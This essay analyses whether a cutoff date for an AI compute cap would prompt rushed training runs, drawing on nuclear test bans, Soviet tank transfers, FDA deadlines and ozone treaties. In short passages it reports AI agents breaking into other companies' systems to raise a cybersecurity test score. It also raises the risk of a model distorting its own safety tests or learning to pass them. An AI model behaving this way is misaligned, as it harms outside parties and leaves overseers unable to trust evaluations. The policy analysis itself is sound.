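The Soviet Union had tried to set the timing of a halt first. According to a newsletter published that October by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Soviet government announced a halt on 31 March, just after completing a large series of tests and after the United States and Britain had published their plans for the spring and summer. If its rivals had stopped too, they would have lost a season of tests, while the Soviet Union would have lost very little. Similarly, an AI developer that has just finished a large training run would have the least to lose from a cap that started at once.

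When its rivals kept testing, the Soviet Union resumed its own tests on 30 September. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) lists 19 tests at that Arctic site in the next 26 days. Their published yields add up to about 12.8 megatons, almost four times the total for the site's five tests in February and March.

The deadline explains this series less well than it explains the American one. Soviet leaders had agreed to start talks on 31 October but not to stop testing that day, and they held two more small tests on 1 and 3 November. They also claimed the right to match the tests that the United States and Britain had held since March. But they then stopped testing for almost three years.

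Khalturin and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union used the testing moratorium to prepare a large new area at Novaya Zemlya for explosions of around 100 megatons. From September 1961 it held 24 atmospheric tests there in eight weeks, with a total yield of 86 megatons, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A temporary compute cap could likewise end in a burst of large training runs if developers spent it building data centres.

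### Atmospheric tests before the ban of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Underground tests would remain legal, and Soviet workers had been digging tunnels for them at Novaya Zemlya since 1960. Khalturin and colleagues report that the Soviet Union halted the digging because of the negotiations and put almost all the site's resources into finishing its atmospheric programme. It held 35 atmospheric tests there between August and December 1962, with a total yield of 133 megatons. Digging resumed in August 1963, the month the three governments signed the ban.

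This is the clearest precedent for AI companies moving chips from smaller experiments, which a cap would still allow, to one large run. But the arms race also contributed to the number of tests. The United States conducted 96 in 1962, after the Soviet Union surprised it by ending the moratorium.

### A limit on size with 21 months' notice

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the arms control agreement most like a compute cap, because it limited the size of nuclear tests, not their number. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 3 July 1974. It banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but only from 31 March 1976.

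The laboratories had little warning before the treaty was signed. Timerbaev (2007), one of the Soviet negotiators, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the delegations wrote the text in about three weeks and left the limit blank for the leaders to fill in at their summit. He quotes a former US official as saying that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, thought this too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister. Nixon then proposed 150.

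Under the treaty, each government could still keep and build warheads of any size, so a large design tested before the deadline had much the same status as an AI model exempted from a compute cap. The table compares American tests that the US Department of Energy lists at 200 kilotons or more with the total yield of Soviet tests at Novaya Zemlya, as reported by Khalturin and colleagues.

| Year | Large US tests | Soviet yield at Novaya Zemlya (megatons) |
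|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1970 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1971 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1972 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1973 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 1974 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 1975 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 1976, to 31 March | 7 | 0 |
| 1976, from 1 April | 0 | 0.1 |

The United States held seven large tests in the five years from 1969 to 1973, and twelve during the notice period. The first was in May 1975, ten months after the signature. Seven were in the first eleven weeks of 1976, including two on 17 March, two weeks before the limit began. Some were probably due anyway, because the United States was developing new missile warheads. But it had gone almost two years without a test of this size, and so many just before the deadline are hard to explain unless the laboratories were trying to beat it.

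The length of the notice period seems to have limited the size of the tests American laboratories could add. They added mostly small tests in the ten weeks they had in 1958, but could prepare large ones when they had 21 months. AI developers would face a similar constraint, since their largest training runs also take months.

The evidence of a Soviet rush is weaker. The Soviet Union held six tests at Novaya Zemlya during the notice period, with a total yield of 7.6 megatons. That averages 3.8 megatons a year for 1974 and 1975, compared with 2.8 for the previous five years. But the total for 1973 alone was 7.8 megatons, including the two largest Soviet underground tests ever, and the treaty talks did not begin until the following spring. Sea ice also confined most tests at the site to August through November, so the notice period contained only two testing seasons.

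Timerbaev writes that by the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads and had much less need for very large tests. If so, the approaching deadline did little to make such tests more valuable to the Soviet Union. Judging by the American figures, the US laboratories seem to have still had plenty they wanted to test. The reduced need for large tests may also help explain why the two governments agreed to the limit. A compute cap would lack this advantage if governments proposed it while developers still found larger training runs worthwhile.

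The Soviet weapons agencies still wanted some larger tests, though. Timerbaev remembers them asking for a quota of one or two above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. The Americans would not discuss specific numbers, and a quota would have needed stricter monitoring than the Soviet government would accept. It might have reduced the rush, because the laboratories could have held some of their large tests after March 1976.

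Testing a warhead design before the deadline gave only a limited advantage. In the 1980s the United States developed the W88, a warhead of about 475 kilotons, without testing anything above 150 kilotons. Designers could test parts of a large weapon, or a version with a reduced yield, and calculate the rest. AI developers might similarly find ways to match an exempted model without breaking the cap.

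The limit did work for the remaining tests. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* notes that each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit. Soviet testing became smaller but more frequent. *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* lists 104 tests totaling 21.2 megatons for 1971–1975 and 131 tests totaling 4.8 megatons for the next five years, so the average yield fell from about 200 kilotons to 37. The figures for both periods include explosions for civilian purposes such as digging canals.

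### The last French and Chinese tests

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, opened in Geneva in January 1994. In May 1995 most of the world's governments agreed that the negotiators should finish no later than 1996. At the time of that agreement, China was still testing, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France had stopped. France had done so under a moratorium that President François Mitterrand declared in April 1992.

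On 13 June 1995, less than a month after taking office, President Jacques Chirac announced that France would hold eight final nuclear tests between September and the following May and then sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The French government gave three main reasons for the tests: to finish qualifying a new submarine warhead, to check that existing weapons were reliable, and to collect data for the computer simulations that would replace testing. France held six tests on two Pacific atolls between 5 September 1995 and 27 January 1996, and Chirac then ended the series early.

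Chirac also said that Mitterrand had stopped testing slightly too soon, before the previous series was complete. This supports the view that France had planned the final series regardless of the treaty. France had held six tests in 1991, so the final series, which followed three years without tests, was about the size of an ordinary year's programme. The treaty mainly explains why Chirac acted within weeks of taking office and set an end date. France would probably have held more tests in the 1990s if nobody had been discussing a ban.

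The series also led to riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French wine in several countries, and Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors. These consequences belong in C, the cost of hurrying. AI developers might avoid most of them, because seismometers around the world can detect a nuclear test, while a training run looks from outside like a data centre's usual work.

China held two nuclear tests a year from 1994 to 1996. After the test of 8 June 1996, it announced that it would hold one more before September and then stop. It did so on 29 July, and its moratorium began the next day. The Chinese government stressed that it had tested far less than the other nuclear powers and said it needed the tests to make sure its weapons were safe and reliable. Foreign analysts thought it was also developing smaller warheads for new missiles.

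China roughly doubled its testing rate, from four tests in 1987–1991 to nine between 1992 and July 1996, but the increase began two years before the treaty negotiations. Chinese planners may have foreseen a ban once Russia and France stopped testing, or they may have had new warheads ready. US intelligence analysts examined how the impending treaty was affecting Chinese tests, and the National Security Archive has published a declassified document on the question. The timing of the final test is easier to attribute to the treaty, because China announced in advance that it would be the last. France and China signed the treaty in September 1996.

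### Soviet tanks east of the Urals

Before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the Soviet Union tried to keep weapons it already had. NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed the treaty on 19 November 1990. It limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Governments had to destroy or convert most of their weapons above the limits in this area, but weapons east of the Urals did not count towards the limits.

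In the two years or so before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved about 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces across the Urals, including more than 16,000 tanks. When it signed, it declared almost 21,000 tanks in the treaty area, against a limit of 13,150. It therefore had to remove fewer than 8,000, about a third as many as if it had moved none.

The transfers weren't a violation, because the treaty did not exist yet. The Soviet government also had other reasons for them. Mikhail Gorbachev had promised in December 1988 to make large cuts to Soviet forces in Europe, Soviet troops were leaving Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and the army wanted to replace older equipment in Asia. The withdrawals explain why so much equipment had to be moved, but not why so much of it went beyond the Urals instead of to bases in the western Soviet Union, where the treaty would have counted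 it.

Western governments objected to the transfers, and then to the Soviet Union's relabelling of three army divisions as coastal defence forces, which it claimed the treaty did not cover. The United States delayed ratification until the two sides settled both disputes on 14 June 1991. The Soviet Union agreed to count the three divisions towards the treaty's limits and to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of the equipment it had moved, about a quarter of the total, by the end of 1995. Russia inherited this commitment and missed the deadline. The other three quarters of the equipment stayed outside the limits, though much of it rusted in open storage.

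A government joining an AI treaty could similarly ship chips to a country outside the coalition before inspectors counted them. It could start during the talks, well before the MIRI draft's deadline for declaring chips. Hiding a model would be easier still. Western satellites could watch trains carrying tanks across Russia, but they could not see a company copying a model's weights to a foreign data centre over the internet. The copy also would not deteriorate in storage, as tanks do.

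### Whether a last round buys consent

Allowing a rush can reduce opposition to a treaty. Weapons laboratories and generals often have enough influence to block one, and they may stop resisting if they can first finish their most important work. Chirac offered this bargain openly by promising to sign the test ban treaty after the final French tests. France had earlier wanted the treaty to allow very small explosions, but it backed a complete ban in August 1995, shortly before the tests began. In 1998, France and Britain became the first nuclear powers to ratify the treaty. The transfers across the Urals may likewise have made the conventional forces treaty easier to accept for the many Soviet generals who disliked it.

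The strongest testimony comes from Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister in the 1990s. According to Khalturin and colleagues, he wrote that a series of hydrodynamic experiments at Novaya Zemlya in 1995 and 1996 had "super positive" results and allowed Russia to sign the test ban. Such experiments study how bomb materials behave without setting off a nuclear explosion. Russia had held no full tests since 1990 and did not need a last round of them before signing. Mikhailov had also worked as a weapons designer and had strong reason to present the experiments as essential.

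The American case suggests that governments can win consent in other ways. A 1992 law allowed the United States up to 15 more tests before October 1996, but President Bill Clinton conducted none. The government instead gave the weapons laboratories a large, long-term budget for supercomputers and experiments to maintain the weapons without testing. The laboratories' directors accepted this, and the United States signed the treaty in 1996. The Senate rejected it three years later, partly because opponents doubted that these methods could replace tests. It's impossible to know whether 15 more tests would have changed enough votes.

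Whether a last round is worth allowing depends on how much it helps and how much damage it does. Let p be the chance that governments adopt the cap without a last round, p′ the chance with one, and L the share of the cap's benefit that the last round destroys. Allowing it makes sense if

p′ × (1 − L) > p

If a last round raised the chance of adoption from 40% to 60%, it would be worth allowing as long as it destroyed less than a third of the benefit. For the nuclear treaties, the loss was probably small, because France and China already had working arsenals and a few more tests made them only slightly more dangerous.

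For AI, L could be much larger, because a last round of unusually large training runs might produce the kind of dangerous model the cap was meant to prevent. In that case L would be close to 1, and no increase in the chance of adoption could make up for it. A last round would be easier to justify if the runs were only slightly larger than earlier ones.

Governments could also limit the last round of training runs before the cap, as they did with nuclear tests. Chirac announced a maximum of eight tests, and Eisenhower approved the Hardtack II tests from lists of their expected yields and dates. But Hardtack II grew from 16 to 37 tests in two months, counting the safety tests, because the laboratories kept asking for more and Eisenhower kept agreeing.

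## Safety shortcuts in runs hurried to meet a deadline

American weapons laboratories carried out 37 nuclear tests in the seven weeks before the moratorium of 1958. AI developers would be under similar pressure to finish large training runs before a cap, and they might take safety shortcuts to save time. A company could start a run before it had secured the data centre, keep going when something looked wrong, or give testers days with the finished model instead of months.

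Some of the resulting harm could come during training, before anyone outside the company has used the model. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios's report doesn't link the incident to any deadline, but it shows that an AI system can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Thieves could also copy the weights from a poorly protected data centre, and a later cap wouldn't undo the theft.

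If the company releases the model too early, the public encounters faults that nobody has found yet. This is more likely if the treaty bases its cutoff on the release date, as the EU does, rather than the training date, because a release-date cutoff rewards an early launch.

Flaws could also last longer under a cap. Today a company can replace a faulty model within months. Under a cap it could not legally train another model that large, and limits on further training might rule out some repairs, so customers might still be using the faulty model years later.

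### A model of rivals who trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much risk developers would take in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

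A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. It accepts defeat only if

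s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or 1 if Δ is at least e. If e is 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. With a lead of only 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If it chose a higher safety level in either case, the second team would overtake it.

Averaging over all possible capabilities, with μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

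| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Teams know everybody's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The model assumes a single winner and an arbitrary exchange rate between safety and speed, so these percentages are not forecasts. But the last column raises a problem for a compute cap. If a treaty made companies declare their chips before the cutoff, they could also learn how close their rivals were. Inspectors could keep the declarations confidential, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach agreements.

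### What a fixed date adds

In the race model, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. A cutoff date can put even that leader under pressure, and would do the same to a company with no rivals at all, because it has to beat the calendar. Here is an invented plan for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 H100s:

| Task | Days | Has to happen before the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the data centre and test environments | 30 | Yes |
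| Training | 117 | Yes |
| Pauses to investigate problems | 20 | Yes |
| Testing the finished model | 90 | No |

The first three tasks take 167 days, which fits within six months' notice, but five months' notice would leave the company about two weeks short. It could make up the time by skipping half of the security work or by making the run 13% smaller. The smaller run would probably produce an only slightly weaker model, so a company that planned ahead would gain little from skipping security work.

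Problems that turn up late in a run are harder to plan for. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security and expanded monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. No cap was coming, so the pause only postponed the work. If a cap had been about to take effect, the company would have lost those two weeks of training for good, which would be two thirds of the stage if it had planned to finish with three weeks of reinforcement learning. A manager who saw a worrying result that close to a cap would have a strong reason to let the run continue.

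Developers facing a deadline have less reason to cut corners, in one respect, than teams in the race model. Only one team can win the race, but any number of developers can meet a deadline, so a company doesn't automatically lose when a rival cuts corners. It would still want a larger AI model than its rivals have, and might give up precautions to get one.

### Drug approvals before review deadlines

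Researchers have studied whether deadlines lead to careless safety checks at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies, and in return it promises to review most applications by a deadline, now six months for priority drugs and ten months for others. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

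In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA pointed out mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that summer. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures. They are the percentages of drugs that the FDA or the maker later withdrew, or that received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

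| | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |

The gap remained after the correction, but the corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others, so reclassifying a handful would change the result noticeably.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadline era began in 1992. Among 337 drugs from that era, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning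 and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers ran out of time for the last steps, such as settling a drug's label and the plan for managing its risks. They also point out that everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to emerge. An AI company would face the same imbalance before a cutoff.

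In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the 2012 result. They found clear errors in the data and objected that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After they cleaned the data and added such variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but Carpenter's team was also defending its own earlier finding.

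This kind of study could mislead because difficult drugs may both take longer to review and cause more trouble later. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and still found a difference.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) largely avoids the problem by using dates unrelated to how long a drug has been under review. In the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, almost 19% of approvals came in December, when an even spread would give about 8%. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia, but not the other way round. No agency had a formal quota to fill by these dates, so Cohen and colleagues think officials were trying to finish pending work before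 them.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects in the United States and the EU than drugs approved in other months. They weren't more novel, and companies didn't seem to be timing their applications to get a hurried review. Widely used drugs produce more reports, but the American result held up when the researchers accounted for each drug's use. They estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, though they add that faster approval could still do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious.

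The December study makes it fairly believable that people check less carefully when they want to finish by a certain date, though the dispute over the FDA's formal deadlines is unresolved. An AI company would have more at stake than a drug reviewer, because the FDA can still approve a drug after missing a deadline, while a cap would forbid the training run once it took effect.

### Testing at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

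AI companies have shortened safety tests even without a legal deadline. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers with new models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some tests lasted less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one tester called this "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* linked the change to competition from Google, Meta and xAI, as the race model would predict.

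Anthropic disclosed a subtler shortcut in the safety report it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Staff had used the model "under time pressure" to debug the software that was testing it. A model with harmful goals could use such work to distort its own test results. Anthropic found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6 and didn't consider the risk significant, but it warned that if schedules stay compressed, staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

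By the summer of 2026, companies were also delaying work for safety reasons. OpenAI expanded testing of its Astra model and slowed its development because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold even after the two-week pause. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety measures catch up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

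Both companies could expect to resume later. If a cutoff had been a few weeks away, they might not have waited. OpenAI's rules had committed it to pausing once a model reached the critical level, according to Fortune (2026), but a company can rewrite an internal policy if following it becomes too expensive.

### Whether testing can wait until after the cutoff

The FDA's deadlines applied to the safety review itself, while a compute cap would apply only to training. In the invented plan, 90 of the 140 days of safety work come after the run, so the company can do that work after the cutoff. By then its rivals can't train anything larger, and it has less to lose by taking its time. A cap could even lead companies to test for longer than they do today.

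This answers the fear of early release well, provided the company keeps the model locked away until the tests are over. It works best if only one company has an exempted model of that size. If several finish in time, they will still compete to launch first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, closely matched rivals take the most risk.

Postponing safety work until after the deadline works less well for harm that occurs during training. A model in pre-training only predicts text, but in reinforcement learning it may write programs, use tools and act inside computer systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable. Reinforcement learning also comes near the end of a run, when the deadline is closest. A developer could postpone this stage until after the cutoff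 only if the treaty allowed enough further training.

Companies also use new models internally before releasing them. AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed", as Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'*. A company racing to finish a run would be tempted to use its newest checkpoint to help with the work before testing it properly.

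In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang proposes a rule that would delay internal use of new checkpoints without holding up the training run. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, at first 10 and perhaps eventually 90, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety tests, but could keep training it. annawang rejects a ban on training during the wait, partly because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. Such a ban would also use up the time left to train before a cap took effect. Under the proposed rule, the developer would lose only the checkpoint's help during the wait, though the rule wouldn't prevent accidents in the training itself.

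Late tests may also find a flaw that the company can't repair. It would then have to either give up a model that cost billions and that it could not legally replace, or persuade itself that the flaw was tolerable. The tests may also be inconclusive. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on the tests. A few extra months would not solve these problems, but a halt lasting years might give researchers time to develop better methods.

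Cohen and colleagues suggest that drugs approved in busy periods get a second review before going on sale. A treaty could similarly require outside testers to examine every model finished during the notice period before its owner may use it. The owner would then gain nothing by hurrying its own tests, and would know before starting the run that a badly flawed model might never earn money.

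## Choosing the cutoff date

A rule that outsiders must test every model finished during the notice period would make rushing less rewarding. An earlier cutoff date could discourage rushing more, because those models would not be exempt. A treaty could exempt models finished before it enters into force, before governments sign it, before they announce it, or before they begin talks.

### Four possible dates

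The invented treaty of 2028 and 2029 can illustrate the choice. Suppose a second company finished a model called Elm, also above the cap, in March 2028, when diplomats were already talking in private but the public didn't know about the talks.

| Cutoff date | Exempted models | Public notice a rush could use | Who could complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2029, entry into force | Alder, Elm, Birch | 12 months | Companies that held back while rivals hurried |
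| 1 December 2028, signature | Alder, Elm | 6 months | Birch's owner, four months into its run |
| 1 June 2028, announcement | Alder, Elm | None | Companies that had spent months preparing a run |
| 1 January 2028, before the talks | Alder | None | Elm's owner, which had no warning |

Entry into force is the easiest cutoff date to check, because inspectors can list the models that exist on that day. But it also leaves a developer with 100,000 H100s time for three training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues use this date in the MIRI draft, where they class any training of an AI created before the agreement enters into force as post-training, which has a lower limit.

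Setting the cutoff at the signing of a deal halves the time for a rush, but there may be no signing. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that a deal between the United States and China would probably not consist of signing a big treaty and going home. He expects hundreds of officials on each side to stay in constant contact, as the Americans and Soviets did during the Second World War.

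If the cutoff date is before the talks, developers can't earn an exemption by anything they do after hearing about the cap. But owners would have to prove that their models existed by that date, when they had no reason to keep evidence of a model's age. Negotiators would also know which models each country had on every possible date, so they would argue for dates based on which countries could keep their models.

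### Racing to beat the announcement

Using the announcement date as the cutoff looks like a good compromise, because it excludes runs like Birch. But it removes the incentive to rush only if the announcement surprises developers and they believe governments will stick to that cutoff.

A surprise is unlikely, because leaders hold summits, drafts leak, and AI companies employ lobbyists. A developer that expects an announcement can start a run early and hope to finish first. If the chance of an announcement in any month is h, a run that takes m months will finish in time with probability

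(1 − h)ᵐ

In the earlier example, rushing cost $3 billion and had an expected payoff of $6 billion after allowing for rollback. For a four-month run, and assuming that the cap is certain to follow the announcement, the figures become:

| Monthly chance of an announcement | Chance of finishing first | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | $4.9 billion |
| 10% | 66% | $3.9 billion |
| 20% | 41% | $2.5 billion |
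| 30% | 24% | $1.4 billion |

The developer should rush in the top two cases but not in the others. If it thought the cap had only a 50% chance of taking effect, it shouldn't rush in any of them. Rushing is actually slightly more attractive than this, because the developer could save some of the cost by abandoning the run when the cap was announced. An announcement-date cutoff therefore weakens a rush and moves it earlier, but doesn't rule it out.

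Australia, for example, announced a capital gains tax on 19 September 1985 and applied it to assets bought from the next day onwards. Parliament didn't pass the law until 1986, but buyers gained nothing by rushing to buy in the meantime. Assets bought before the cutoff are still exempt. However, the government had published a draft plan for the tax in June 1985, so investors had more than three months to buy before the cutoff.

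### Doubt that the date will hold

After the announcement, a developer might still rush if it expected governments to move the cutoff. Let s be the chance that they move it far enough for the new model to qualify. The condition for rushing becomes

q × s × V(1 − r) > C

With the earlier figures, if the cap is certain to take effect (q = 1), the developer should rush if s is above 50%. If q is 60%, s has to be above 83%. Governments therefore only need to convince developers that the date probably won't change.

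But a rush could make the cutoff date less likely to hold. If ten companies trained large models after the announcement, they and the customers who depended on their models would lobby for a later cutoff. Each developer that rushed would raise s for the others.

An early cutoff also doesn't make training illegal before the cap takes effect. Birch's owner could sell access to its model from February to June 2029 and then withdraw it. Four months of sales might not cover the cost of a giant run, but a dangerous model could do harm in that time.

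### Baseline years in the ozone treaties

The treaties that protect the ozone layer are an example of how negotiators choose cutoff dates. They limit each country's output of certain gases to a share of what it produced or used in a baseline period. If that period has not started yet, a country can get a larger allowance by producing more during it.

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, used 1986 as its baseline for CFCs, a family of gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Formal negotiations on the protocol had opened only in December 1986, when the baseline year was almost over. The chemical industry's statistics, which leave out most communist countries, give these approximate figures for the two main CFCs:

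| Year | Output (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1986 (baseline) | 750 |
| 1987 | 810 |
| 1988 | 800 |
| 1989 (first limit from July) | 680 |
| 1990 | 460 |

Output grew by about 7% in 1986, the baseline year, and 8% in 1987, so there is no sign that producers inflated the baseline. The 1987 increase earned them no extra allowance. It probably came from ordinary demand, perhaps with some stockpiling, since production remained unrestricted until July 1989.

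Even this baseline had an exception, because the Soviet Union was building CFC factories under its five-year plan. The protocol let a country add a new factory's output to its 1986 figure if the factory was under construction or contracted for before the signing date, provided for in the country's laws before 1987, and finished by the end of 1990. Developers that had begun large training runs could expect their governments to ask for a similar exception.

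The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 extended the system to HFCs, which had replaced CFCs and strongly warm the climate. Rich countries got a baseline in the past, 2011–2013. The United States, Canada and Mexico had proposed the same years for developing countries, while India had proposed 2028–2030. The compromise gave most developing countries, including China, a baseline of 2020–2022, and gave India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states 2024–2026. China therefore had more than three years' notice of the period that would count.

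Chinese manufacturers used that notice to add capacity and sell R-32, a common air-conditioning gas, at or below cost during the baseline years, which the Chinese trade press called a battle for quotas. The government then divided its 2024 production quotas among companies according to their output in 2020–2022. The price of R-32 more than doubled during 2024, so companies that had accepted losses for larger quotas were well rewarded. American gun makers had expected a similar reward in 1994 but didn't get it.

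It's hard to say how much extra gas companies made because of the baseline, since the pandemic disrupted demand in the same years and the air conditioner market was growing. But selling at a loss makes more sense as a bid for quotas than as a response to demand. India's baseline period ends this month, and complete figures are not yet available.

Developing countries had a fair reason to want later baseline years. Many were still switching to HFCs, so an early baseline would have locked in their low use. Countries without large AI models could make the same objection to an early cutoff, especially if it exempted mostly American models. The comparison is inexact, because a baseline gives a country the right to keep producing, while a cutoff lets a developer keep only the models it has already trained. But both reward activity before a certain date, and the Kigali Amendment suggests that governments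 may accept a future date to win over countries that are behind.

### Obligations between signature and entry into force

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". This duty lasts until the treaty takes effect or the state makes clear that it won't join. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

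Courts have occasionally struck down measures adopted shortly before a ban on them began. In *Opel Austria v Council* (1997), an EU court annulled a duty on Austrian gearboxes that the EU had imposed less than two weeks before a trade agreement forbidding it took effect.

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention would do little to prevent a rush. If a treaty exempts every model finished before entry into force, a government can reply that the treaty allows what it is doing. The United States could have said the same about its large nuclear tests of 1975 and early 1976, because the Threshold Test Ban Treaty delayed its limit until 31 March 1976. Article 18 might cover an extreme case, such as a state training the kind of AI system that the compute treaty was meant to prevent.

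The article also does not cover the months before signature. An early draft would have applied the duty to states that had agreed to negotiate, but governments removed that part at the conference that adopted the convention.

Provisional application is a stronger tool. Article 25 of the convention lets governments agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact did this with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in July 1992, about four months before it formally took effect. If the two governments in the invented example applied the training ban from the day they signed, they would cut the effective notice period from twelve months to six.

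A government can usually end provisional application by giving notice, so rivals may not fully trust it. Governments also have reason to be wary of it. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally, but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion under the treaty to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Both tools also bind states, not companies. A president who signs a treaty may be unable to stop a private training run until the legislature acts, unless an existing law already grants that power, as New Zealand's Arms Act did in 2019.

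### Whether a published warning is fair notice

If the legislature acts later, it may have to set a cutoff date earlier than the law itself. The main objection to retroactive rules is that people can't obey a law that doesn't exist yet. The US Supreme Court said in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that fairness requires "an opportunity to know what the law is". A government could also abuse this power by looking at which companies had trained which models and then choosing a date that hurt one of them. Investors who feared this would be less willing to fund any AI project, including harmless ones.

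These objections are strongest for a cutoff before the talks, because Elm's owner broke no rule and could not have known that one was coming. The objections are weaker for a cutoff on the announcement date, because a company that starts a run after the announcement knows the risk it is taking.

A cutoff also does not have to punish anyone for past training. The US Constitution forbids criminal laws that punish acts that were legal at the time, so Congress could not send anyone to prison for training Elm in March 2028. A ban on running Elm from June 2029 is different because it regulates what the company does after the law takes effect. The company would still lose most of what it had spent, so the rule could seem unfair even if a court allowed it.

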